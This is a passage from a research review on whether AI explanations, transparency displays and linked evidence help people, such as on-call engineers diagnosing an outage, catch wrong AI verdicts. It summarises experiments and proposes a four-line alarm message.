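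In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether people earned above a certain income or whether students passed a course. Participants saw an AI's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants followed the prediction significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in following the AI when explanations were shown came from cases where the AI was wrong.

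People followed the extremely persuasive text less readily than the neutral one and took much longer to respond to it, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off. The neutral text was still enough to increase reliance, so a designer can't make an explanation safe by removing the persuasive language.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a field experiment with similar results, run by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In it, 228 experienced evaluators screened real proposals for MIT Solve, a competition for projects with a social purpose. Some worked alone, some received a language model's recommendation, and some received the same recommendation with a written explanation. Recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Explanations made them comply more but did not improve their decisions,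 because they too often rejected proposals when the model mistakenly recommended it.

"Mistaken" here means that an independent expert panel would have let the proposal through. Experts can reasonably disagree about which projects are promising, whereas an outage has a more definite right answer. The experiment is still useful evidence because the evaluators were doing a realistic version of their usual work.

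### Doctors and lay people looking at skin

A study of skin lesions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 had more encouraging results for professionals. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed lesions from images. They received an AI's prediction alone, with a written explanation, or with pictures of similar conditions.

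The results for lay people fit the pattern of the other experiments. When the AI was right, explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. They also often became more confident in a wrong diagnosis after reading an explanation for it.

Physicians were harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With explanations, however, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. That might help an on-call engineer even if the diagnosis stayed the same, because an unsure engineer can check another graph or wake a colleague.

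The physicians could compare the explanation with the image and with what they had learned about skin. Engineers can make a similar comparison when a familiar service fails, but they may be more like the lay people when the service belongs to another team.

### Reasoning against what only the engineer knows

An engineer often has information that the aid lacks, such as what a release was for or which team is running a test tonight. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment on this kind of private knowledge. Its 752 online participants acted as hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company would hire. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a rating for personality, which mattered more than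 either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

Participants decided first on their own, then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. The recommendation came with no reasoning, a brief line of reasoning, or a longer version that reached the same conclusion in three ways.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
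|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Longer | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People agreed less with the AI when they knew more than it did, but those who saw its reasoning adjusted less and gained significantly less from their extra knowledge. This loss is somewhat smaller than it appears in the last column, because seeing the reasoning had already modestly improved people's accuracy when they and the AI had the same information, which left them less to gain. Visible reasoning raised agreement by only about four percentage points when participants had the extra rating, and most of them still used it.

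The effect appeared in the experiment even though people had already committed to an answer, so asking engineers for their own suspicion first would not necessarily protect them from a persuasive explanation. The brief reasoning also influenced people about as much as the longer version, so cutting a page of reasoning to two sentences saves the engineer time but may not reduce its influence.

An engineer's knowledge can be stronger evidence than a personality rating. If the release only changed the wording on a button, the explanation about unreleased connections is almost certainly false, whereas a low personality score only makes hiring less likely. Engineers may hold on to such a fact more firmly than the participants held on to their rating, if they remember it while reading.

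### The mistakes readers notice

The case for showing reasoning depends on readers noticing its errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations, each paired with a picture. Each of 800 online participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
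|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions but missed most omissions. When they missed an error, they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. These figures are probably optimistic, because the question prompted readers to look for an error. On the other hand, moral questions have no agreed answer to check against, and some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating.

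The explanation for the 02:40 verdict never mentions storage, though the facts it gives are true and consistent. Readers find this type of flaw the hardest to see. Such omissions may be common, since Park and colleagues found them to be the most frequent flaw in the reasoning of the six models they examined.

Models also had trouble spotting omissions, but asking a more specific question helped considerably. A model detected 31% of omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when given a list of error types to look for, without raising more false alarms. An aid could use a second model in this way to check what a diagnosis has left out. The experiment did not test the specific question on people, though an aid could easily print "What else could fill the pool?" below a verdict.

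Confident wording seems to make readers less alert to errors. In the same experiment, 47% of readers reported an error when the reasoning was neutrally worded and 41% when it used phrases such as "without doubt", although their trust hardly changed. Both figures include people who read sound reasoning, so they don't measure how many planted errors readers caught. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on decisions. Its 68 participants accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, 91% when it ended with neither certainty nor doubt, and 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt. The researchers added these statements to both sound and flawed reasoning, so the statements did not help participants judge which answers to accept.

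The participants also accepted fewer answers when the reasoning contained a mistake (86%, compared with 94% for sound reasoning). In the example that Sun and colleagues give, the AI correctly said in both versions that Miami is not on the West Coast of the United States, but the flawed reasoning placed the city in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have underrelied on the AI. An engineer who spots a wrong detail in a trace might similarly dismiss a right diagnosis, since either can be wrong when the other is right.

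Sun and colleagues also varied when people saw the reasoning. Showing the text at once, after a delay or only when people clicked for it made no significant difference. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it provides little evidence that hiding the text behind a link makes it less persuasive.

### Plain steps and impressive plans

When an aid shows its reasoning, the layout affects how well people find mistakes in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited in university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, facts and logic. The final answer was always right, but the researchers planted one error in some of the texts and asked participants to find the faulty step.

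| Format | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Split into smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

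Participants liked the plan best, but they found errors in it much less often than in plain steps. They thought the version split into smaller problems was best for locating errors and for critical evaluation, although it produced the most false alarms.

Each percentage in the two error columns is based on about two dozen judgements, so the gap in false alarms between the best and worst formats is a difference of about three people. The much larger gap in finding errors is harder to attribute to chance. The plain-step explanations were also short, averaging about four steps, and were very unlike the long raw traces in the logic and exam experiments. An aid that shows its reasoning should probably present it as a few plain steps, each making one claim the engineer can check.

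The experiment measured how well people find a mistake after being asked to look for one. None of the answers were wrong, so it didn't test whether people would reject a wrong diagnosis.

### What to hide at 02:40

On this evidence, hiding the reasoning is unlikely to make engineers follow more wrong diagnoses and may make them follow slightly fewer, but it will probably make them reject more right ones. Written reasons increased overreliance among tutors, evaluators and lay people judging skin lesions. The main exception is the exam experiment, where full traces led people to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. No experiment gives good reason to expect a fluent explanation to protect people from a wrong verdict.

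None of these experiments involved engineers in an outage, and few put people under time pressure. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that overloaded teachers might follow the AI and skip its explanations. If engineers did the same, the explanations would neither help nor harm them. If they skimmed the explanations instead, they might be swayed by the confident tone without noticing the gaps, which would be worse than reading them properly or ignoring them.

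Several experiments also made people wait for the text, whereas an engineer can scroll past it. In the hiring experiment it appeared word by word at 20 words a second, and in the experiment with persuasive explanations people couldn't respond until it had finished. The AIs were also wrong far more often than a good diagnostic aid is in 2026, including half the time in the logic and exam experiments. An engineer might stop reading the reasoning after fifty correct diagnoses, and no one has tested how they would then handle the next one.

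The biggest difference from Palod and colleagues' study is that engineers can check the model's answers. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't verify, to isolate the effect of the text. In earlier work they cite, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In an outage, giving a reason may therefore do more good than harm if it leads the engineer to a revealing graph.

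Until someone runs the experiment with engineers, the sensible default is to leave the model's reasoning out of the alarm message and save the trace for the next day's review, when engineers have time to look for what it omitted. For an alarm the team has never seen, the aid could also give its best argument against its diagnosis. For the 02:40 alarm, one line would be enough: "Against: this release changed no database code."

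## Why displays of an aid's workings help some operators

Even if written reasoning seldom helps people catch a wrong verdict, human-factors researchers have evidence for their long-standing recommendation to show operators more of how automation works. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which this kind of transparency brought a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also made people depend more on the automation. Whether a diagnostic aid should display its workings depends on what the displays in these experiments contained and what the experimenters counted as an improvement.

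### Bars, weights and missing symbols

Most transparency displays consist of numbers, symbols and system states, with few sentences. For example, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the vehicle-assignment task that Tatasciore and Loft used to study time pressure. Students choose between two uninhabited vehicles, each scored on its travel time, how easily others could discover it, and its fuel consumption. Lower scores are better, and percentage weights show how much each score matters for the mission. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path.

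An aid works out the final scores and recommends a vehicle. The display has two versions:

| Version | What it shows besides the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low transparency | The weights, with larger rows for scores that matter more |
| High transparency | The weights, which vehicle the aid rates better on each score, a bar for each final score, a symbol for each condition the aid took into account, and the amount it added or subtracted |

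The aid is wrong on 20% of missions, because it either misses a condition or misjudges its effect. With high transparency, a student can catch the error by comparing two parts of the screen. A rain symbol on the map may have no matching symbol above the bar, or the two numbers may differ.

Many such displays follow a US Army model that sorts information into three levels, covering the automation's goal, its reasoning and the outcome it predicts. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reports that designers have applied the model inconsistently and that the results are too uneven to validate it. Displays labeled "high transparency" in different experiments may therefore have little in common.

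### What "more accurate" means

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments with the vehicle task. With high transparency, people accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject more of the wrong ones, so the improvement in discrimination (d′) came only from accepting more correct ones. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

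The displays reduced underreliance but barely changed overreliance. Full reasoning traces had a similar effect in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. Human-factors researchers tend to call this pattern more accurate use of automation, while Palod and colleagues warned of false trust. The two bodies of research therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they still differ, since written reasons led the tutors and the lay people judging skin lesions to follow more wrong advice.

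The benefit to an engineer could be small. In one of the six experiments, students accepted 92% of right recommendations with high transparency and 88% with low. Suppose a display had the same effect on engineers whose aid is right 90% of the time, and that rejecting a right diagnosis leads to a needless 20-minute search. The display would save an average of 0.9 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.72 minutes, or 43 seconds, per incident, minus any extra time spent reading it.

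A result from Pharmer and colleagues looks better at first. They had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship away from collisions, with an aid that recommended turning left or right. Navigation rules favour passing behind the other ship, which in this task meant turning right. The students learned beforehand that the aid weighed these rules along with safety and efficiency. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment, and 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85%.

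However, the researchers compared two separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, and they had also changed the aid, which had previously ignored the rules. The students also could barely tell good advice from bad. They followed 72% of the correct recommendations to turn and 68% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.1.

In a second experiment, with 56 students, Pharmer and colleagues explained the same three factors to everyone and showed half of them the aid's confidence as a percentage. Seeing the percentage made no significant difference to how often students followed right or wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, likewise found no net benefit from confidence information in the vehicle task.

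### Reactor crews with two kinds of automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic experiments, three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Two dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block certain actions. In the other, automation carried out whole procedures.

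*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes component displays that showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, and separate screens that let crews follow particular controllers and programs. Crews also received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. With this information, they responded faster to upsets, detected more process deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex.

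The results were different for procedure automation, which started the plant from cold while the crew monitored it and stepped in if it stopped. Extra displays showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, and past, ongoing and upcoming actions. Crews with these displays detected fewer process deviations and verified less information than crews without them. Workload, achievement of goals and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next) did not differ.

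In their later report, Skraaning and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that such displays can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Alternatively, crews may have watched the automation's progress instead of the plant. An engineer who follows a live list of the aid's steps might similarly stop looking at the service's own graphs. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they differed in the type of automation, where the information appeared and what the crew had to do.

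Component displays are useful when automation changes something unannounced. Skraaning and colleagues describe the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported too steep a climb. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before two fatal crashes. Neither the cockpit nor the flight manual told the pilots about the system, and they fought it without understanding it. Skraaning and colleagues also note that stability control in cars works silently and saves many lives, so operators don't need to see every automatic action.

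Online services have many automatic functions of this kind. A line such as "Automatic scaling added 20 checkout servers at 02:39" would give the engineer a fact about the service, and perhaps a reason why the database has run out of connections. An explanation of why a model blamed the deployment is a very different kind of information. The results from the component displays support showing facts about the service, but they provide little evidence on whether explaining the model's diagnosis would help.

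### Understanding more, but more slowly

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the output of an automated system that avoids collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, with four levels of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning. The researchers therefore advise care with such displays in time-critical work.

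US Army aviators fared worse with such displays in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four of them handled several tasks at once while automation took over some of the work when their workload called for it. Displaying the automation's state and rationale increased their workload. They understood the situation and anticipated developments better when the display was opaque.

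The difference may come from how much attention people could spare for the display. The navigators' job was to interpret it, whereas the aviators had to fit it in among other tasks. An engineer handling three alarms is more like the aviators. But neither experiment measured how often people followed wrong advice, so neither shows whether the displays affected overreliance.

### When the display replaces the check

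People may treat a transparency display as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) let participants in a vehicle task check the aid's advice with a calculator, but charged them for using it. With more transparency, participants checked less, made no more accurate decisions, and stopped taking extra time over high-risk ones.

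That isn't necessarily a bad result, because if the display served the same purpose as the calculator, participants reached the same accuracy with less effort. Higher stakes did make them verify more and reject more wrong advice, which didn't happen in Johnson's experiment with the invented bone disease. This may be because Loft and colleagues gave participants a way to check the advice, while Johnson's participants could only look and think for longer.

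Experienced pilots also checked less when an aid gave them more information. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA planner that recommends an airport when an aircraft can't land at its destination. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with over 10,000 flight hours, diverted six aircraft per scenario under time pressure. The planner showed its recommendation alone, with the chance of a successful landing on the first attempt (such as 55%), or with both that figure and written reasons for it. The pilots could always open the weather reports and airport charts behind the recommendation.

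Pilots checked the reports or charts 62–65% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, and 28–44% of the time when they also saw the probability, with or without reasons. They did use the probability sensibly when deciding whether to look at other airports. They looked in about 38% of cases when the planner rated a landing as low-risk, compared with 74% when they saw no rating. When it rated the landing as high-risk, they looked about as often as they did without a rating. The written reasons made no real difference to how often pilots checked the reports or charts or looked at other airports.

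This experiment can't show whether the pilots checked too little, because the planner always recommended the best option it could find. The paper's summary reports that pilots agreed with the planner more when it explained more, but the statistical test found no significant effect on agreement, though their trust did rise. Pilots also complained about having to open so many menus to evaluate a recommendation, and many wanted the charts and weather to appear with it. They may have skipped some checks because those checks were slow.

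### Letting operators choose

Vogl and colleagues suggest transparency on demand as one option, such as a button that reveals the aid's workings. Tatasciore and colleagues expected that people who asked for the information would study it more closely. They tested this in two experiments with the vehicle task, one with 73 students and the other with 88.

Each student tried a fixed high level of transparency, a fixed low level, and a level they could choose. They were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they could choose than when the level was fixed. They chose high transparency on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it required only the effort of reading. About a fifth of the students never chose it. A larger penalty for mistakes did not make them choose it more often.

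The fixed high level did not significantly improve overall discrimination in these two experiments either, so they were not an ideal test of letting users choose. But the students' reasons for choosing are relevant to an outage, because they asked for more information on missions they considered difficult. The problem in the 02:40 message looks easy because there was a deployment, the pool is full, and a rollback is one click away. An engineer who finds that convincing has little reason to press a "Show details" button.

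### Why displays and prose might differ

The format may be part of the reason, since a bar chart is quicker to read than a paragraph and has no confident tone. But none of these experiments gave people the same facts as a graphic and as prose, with a mix of right and wrong advice. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed, so it is too early to conclude that prose is the problem. The NASA planner's sentences added nothing to its number, and one experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues linked extra text to a higher workload. But reactor crews reported better situation awareness when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

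Expertise doesn't explain the conflict well either. Licensed reactor crews benefited from one set of displays and did worse with another, and students benefited in several of the vehicle experiments. No study described here compared experts and novices on the same display. Practice with a particular display may matter more. In both experiments on choice, students with high transparency had no advantage over those with low transparency in the first block of missions, but they accepted more right recommendations by the last block. Engineers who see a display only during serious outages might never get enough practice to benefit from it.

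There is better evidence on whether people can check what they see. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) divided 142 students into three groups. One group did the vehicle task without extra information. Another saw bars with the final scores, and the third also saw which conditions the system had counted and by how much. A student who sees only the final score has to redo the sum to check it, but one who also sees the amounts only has to compare them with the map.

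Students who saw the amounts took an average of 15.7 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for those who saw only final scores, and they reported a lower workload. They were not significantly more accurate, either in choosing vehicles or in judging whether the system's information was correct. Students given no extra information were the fastest, at 14.2 seconds.

Both groups with extra information were already good at spotting errors. They correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 93% of missions when the system also recommended a vehicle and 94% when it did not, a small but significant difference. Someone who always answered "accurate" would have been right on about two-thirds of missions. But most readers overlooked missing steps in the moral reasoning that Park and colleagues tested. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the map may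 explain the contrast. It showed every condition that the system should have considered, so an omission left a visible gap, whereas readers of a paragraph must think of the missing item themselves.

Of the four explanations, these experiments clearly separate only accuracy from acceptance. Gegoff and colleagues partly isolate the ease of checking, but format and expertise remain untested.

For the 02:40 alarm, a display that worked like the map would list likely causes whether or not the aid had investigated them:

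| Possible cause | What the aid examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New code | Deployment history | Release at 02:25 |
| Surge in traffic | Requests per minute | Normal |
| Slow storage | Nothing | Unknown |

The "Nothing" in the last row corresponds to the missing rain symbol. Software could fill in the middle column from a log of the aid's queries. The team would have to write the list of causes in advance, and the list would still omit any fault that nobody had thought of.

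## Giving evidence the engineer can check quickly

A list of causes that the aid has and has not examined shows the engineer where to look, but the engineer still has to check them. Checking storage might take twenty seconds if the right graph is one click away, or ten minutes if nobody remembers where it is. In 2023, two groups of researchers argued that support for a verdict reduces overreliance only when it makes checking the verdict quicker and easier than solving the problem unaided.

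### What a check costs

People who receive an AI's answer can accept it, work out their own, or verify it using whatever comes with it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice among these options rather than an unavoidable bias. They argue that people weigh the effort of each option against what they gain by being right, usually without noticing. Accepting the answer takes no effort, so people verify it only when that is easy or a mistake would have serious consequences.

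Most earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute to the tasks used. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation broke the meal down into ingredients. Checking the ingredients took about as much effort as judging the whole meal, so people had little reason to check them.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They add that spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough to do this, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like.

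Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI named an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake without solving the maze.

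The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the small and medium ones. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. For example, a highlighted line is easier to check than a written list of moves such as "left, up, right". Paying people more for a right answer also reduced overreliance, though it had not for Johnson's participants, who had no easy way to check.

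The researchers had also expected a benefit on the medium mazes but found none, which suggests that a check helps only if it takes much less effort than the task. Diagnosing an outage is probably like solving the largest maze in this respect, since it can easily take twenty minutes unaided.

Wrong answers were much easier to catch in the mazes than in an outage, because each one came with a visible flaw. The evidence for a wrong diagnosis may have none. For example, the graph of the full connection pool at 02:40 is accurate but fits either cause.

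### Sources that people seldom open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations against links to outside sources. Its 308 online participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw a language model's answer to each question, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Half of the model's answers were correct. The last column shows discrimination, calculated with the earlier formula.

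| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations led people to follow more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a designer wants. When people had both explanations and sources, they followed nearly as many wrong answers as when they had neither. The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

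Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases that included links. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link still gave its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who ignored the links. People who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of this gap.

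The effort of checking may explain both results. Each link led to a whole web page that the reader had to search for the relevant fact, and people who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question. An engineer given a link to the front page of a monitoring system would also have to search for the relevant evidence.

Links also raised participants' confidence even when the model was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 where there was no explanation. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Kim and colleagues' sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but that isn't guaranteed elsewhere. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite experimental evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support.

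AI answers often mention evidence without supplying it. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 answers from real conversations in which the user replied to something checkable. About 32% of the answers invoked research, reports, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may have lost some links that users saw, though probably not enough to explain the gap. In an alarm message, the equivalent would be "Logs confirm that the deployment exhausted the pool" with no log line to inspect.

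An explanation can also contain evidence that the answer is wrong. Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

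### Evidence beside the verdict

People open evidence far more often when it is right in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 online participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. They could open two evidence documents in the same window, each by clicking once on a box. For each claim, they had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents every time, and only three people never opened any.

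Between 55% and 57% of participants who also received a written explanation opened everything, compared with 83% of those without one. But those with an explanation did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations pointed to specific parts of the documents, which Warren and colleagues suggest made it easier to notice when the AI had misread them. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way.

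Kim and colleagues' experiment also differs in ways other than placement. In a trial run, people read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit. The final version still seems to have encouraged reading. No participants received links to outside pages, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from not having to open another page. It is still reasonable to put a small graph in the alarm message instead of a link to one.

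Participants did not know who had written the documents, and a few found documents more credible simply because they included statistics. An engineer might similarly trust a verdict too much because it comes with "100 of 100 connections in use".

### Original text or an account of it

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared showing people evidence with showing them an explanation of it. Their 162 online participants checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

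The acceptance rates below are estimates, worked out from the published averages for overall accuracy and overall acceptance.

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

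People were fastest with explanations, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An evaluator who looked only at speed and accuracy would therefore have chosen explanations, even though people missed the most errors with them. The estimated d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers.

The explanation also looked more independent than it was. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes gave reasons against a wrong one anyway. A line such as "confirmed by a second model" could mislead engineers in the same way if the second model was instructed to justify the first model's answer.

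But people who saw passages rejected more right answers. Irons and colleagues suspect that participants rejected answers they could not confirm from the passages. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people judged it more accurately with the whole article than with the explanation, and their accuracy with the passages fell in between. A root cause diagnosis usually draws on several observations too, so three matching log lines might leave out one that matters.

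Suppose engineers accepted and rejected verdicts at these rates, losing 60 minutes, as before, when they followed a wrong verdict and 20 when they rejected a right one. If the aid were right 90% of the time, they would lose an average of 4.0 minutes per incident with passages and 3.9 with explanations. If it were right half the time, they would lose 7.4 minutes with passages and 18.0 with explanations. Original evidence is therefore most valuable for unfamiliar alarms. With a very accurate aid, needless rejections could waste more time than the errors that the evidence exposes would have.

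These results apply to people who look at the support. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants seemed not to have used it, but an on-call team has to account for engineers who never open the graph.

### Explanations short enough for a watch

An aid that sends its diagnosis to a phone or watch has very little room for evidence. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations designed to be read at a glance on a simulated smartwatch. Forty-four participants watched short videos of everyday activities, imagined being the person who had filmed them, and accepted or dismissed an AI's suggestion for what to do next on a digital device. The suggestion came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, or with four short items: the person's presumed goal, activity, location and the object they were using.

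The four items added about 1.9 seconds to each decision, compared with 4.6 seconds for the paragraph. People also accepted about seven percentage points more suggestions with the items than with the paragraph or nothing. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether people accepted the right suggestions, so people may have judged the suggestions better or been more easily persuaded. They warn that the added trust may be superficial.

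Hiding the items behind a button, except when the AI was unsure, worked less well, apparently because even one extra tap is enough to put people off. Thirty participants complained about the extra effort, and people accepted fewer suggestions than when the items were always visible.

Participants could compare the items with the video they had just watched, but an engineer who reads "New code, 02:25, pool full" on a watch has nothing to compare it with. A shorter explanation is quicker to read, but it makes the verdict quicker to check only if the remaining words point to something the engineer can see.

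### The record JustDiag keeps

Bi and colleagues built JustDiag to produce evidence that an engineer could inspect. Given an incident, it proposes two to four possible causes and splits each into smaller claims that the data could support or contradict. For example, one of their 66 real incidents involved a sudden flood of connections, heavy load and slow storage. If the flood was the cause, the number of connections should have risen before the load did.

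Specialised AI agents for areas such as networks and storage then examine the measurements. They mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, give a confidence level, and link their findings to the data. JustDiag ranks the causes by the total support for their claims minus the contradictions, giving more weight to important claims and confident judgements.

It then marks the cause as resolved or provisionally resolved, looks for more evidence, or reports that it has stalled. Whatever the outcome, the record lists the leading cause, the alternatives, the findings for and against, the missing evidence and the next check.

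In the connection-flood incident, the flood scored 67 and the storage explanation scored −15. JustDiag still reported a stall, because one finding conflicted with the leading cause and a check that could distinguish that cause from the closest alternative was missing. A version of the system without this record-keeping confidently identified the disk as the cause, whereas the engineers attributed the incident to the flood.

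A record can also look complete when the diagnosis is wrong. In another incident, JustDiag identified disk writes as the cause and marked the case as resolved. Its record showed no significant conflicts, and every claim about the leading cause had been examined. The engineers instead attributed the incident to a burst of traffic that had exhausted the machine, with disk activity as a likely consequence. Anyone checking JustDiag's record would have found plenty of accurate evidence, but it was evidence of a symptom rather than the cause.

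Bi and colleagues report no trial with engineers. Another language model scored the diagnoses against the engineers' accounts, giving JustDiag 57.7 and the version without the record 51.0. It also scored JustDiag higher on process, but diagnoses get a higher process score for recording evidence and alternatives, which is what JustDiag adds. The scores therefore cannot show whether the record would help anyone catch a wrong diagnosis.

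The full record would also be far too long for an alarm message. It contained 61 items and 68 links between them on average, and took more than seven minutes to produce. The useful parts for an engineer at 02:40 are probably the strongest finding on each side and the next check.

### Four lines for the 02:40 alarm

The invented message could carry those parts in four lines:

| Line | Message |
|---|---|
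| Verdict | Likely cause: the 02:25 deployment is exhausting the database connection pool. |
| Best support | 100 of 100 connections in use since 02:38 (graph below). |
| Worst fit | The release changed no database code (see changes). |
| Quick test | Open storage response times. Normal points to the deployment, slow points to storage. |

The message keeps the verdict because people in the timed alien puzzles scored far higher with an AI than without one, even though the AI was sometimes wrong. It leaves out the instruction to roll back because that adds little here, and because for the pilots with ice on their aircraft, wrong commands did more harm than wrong diagnoses.

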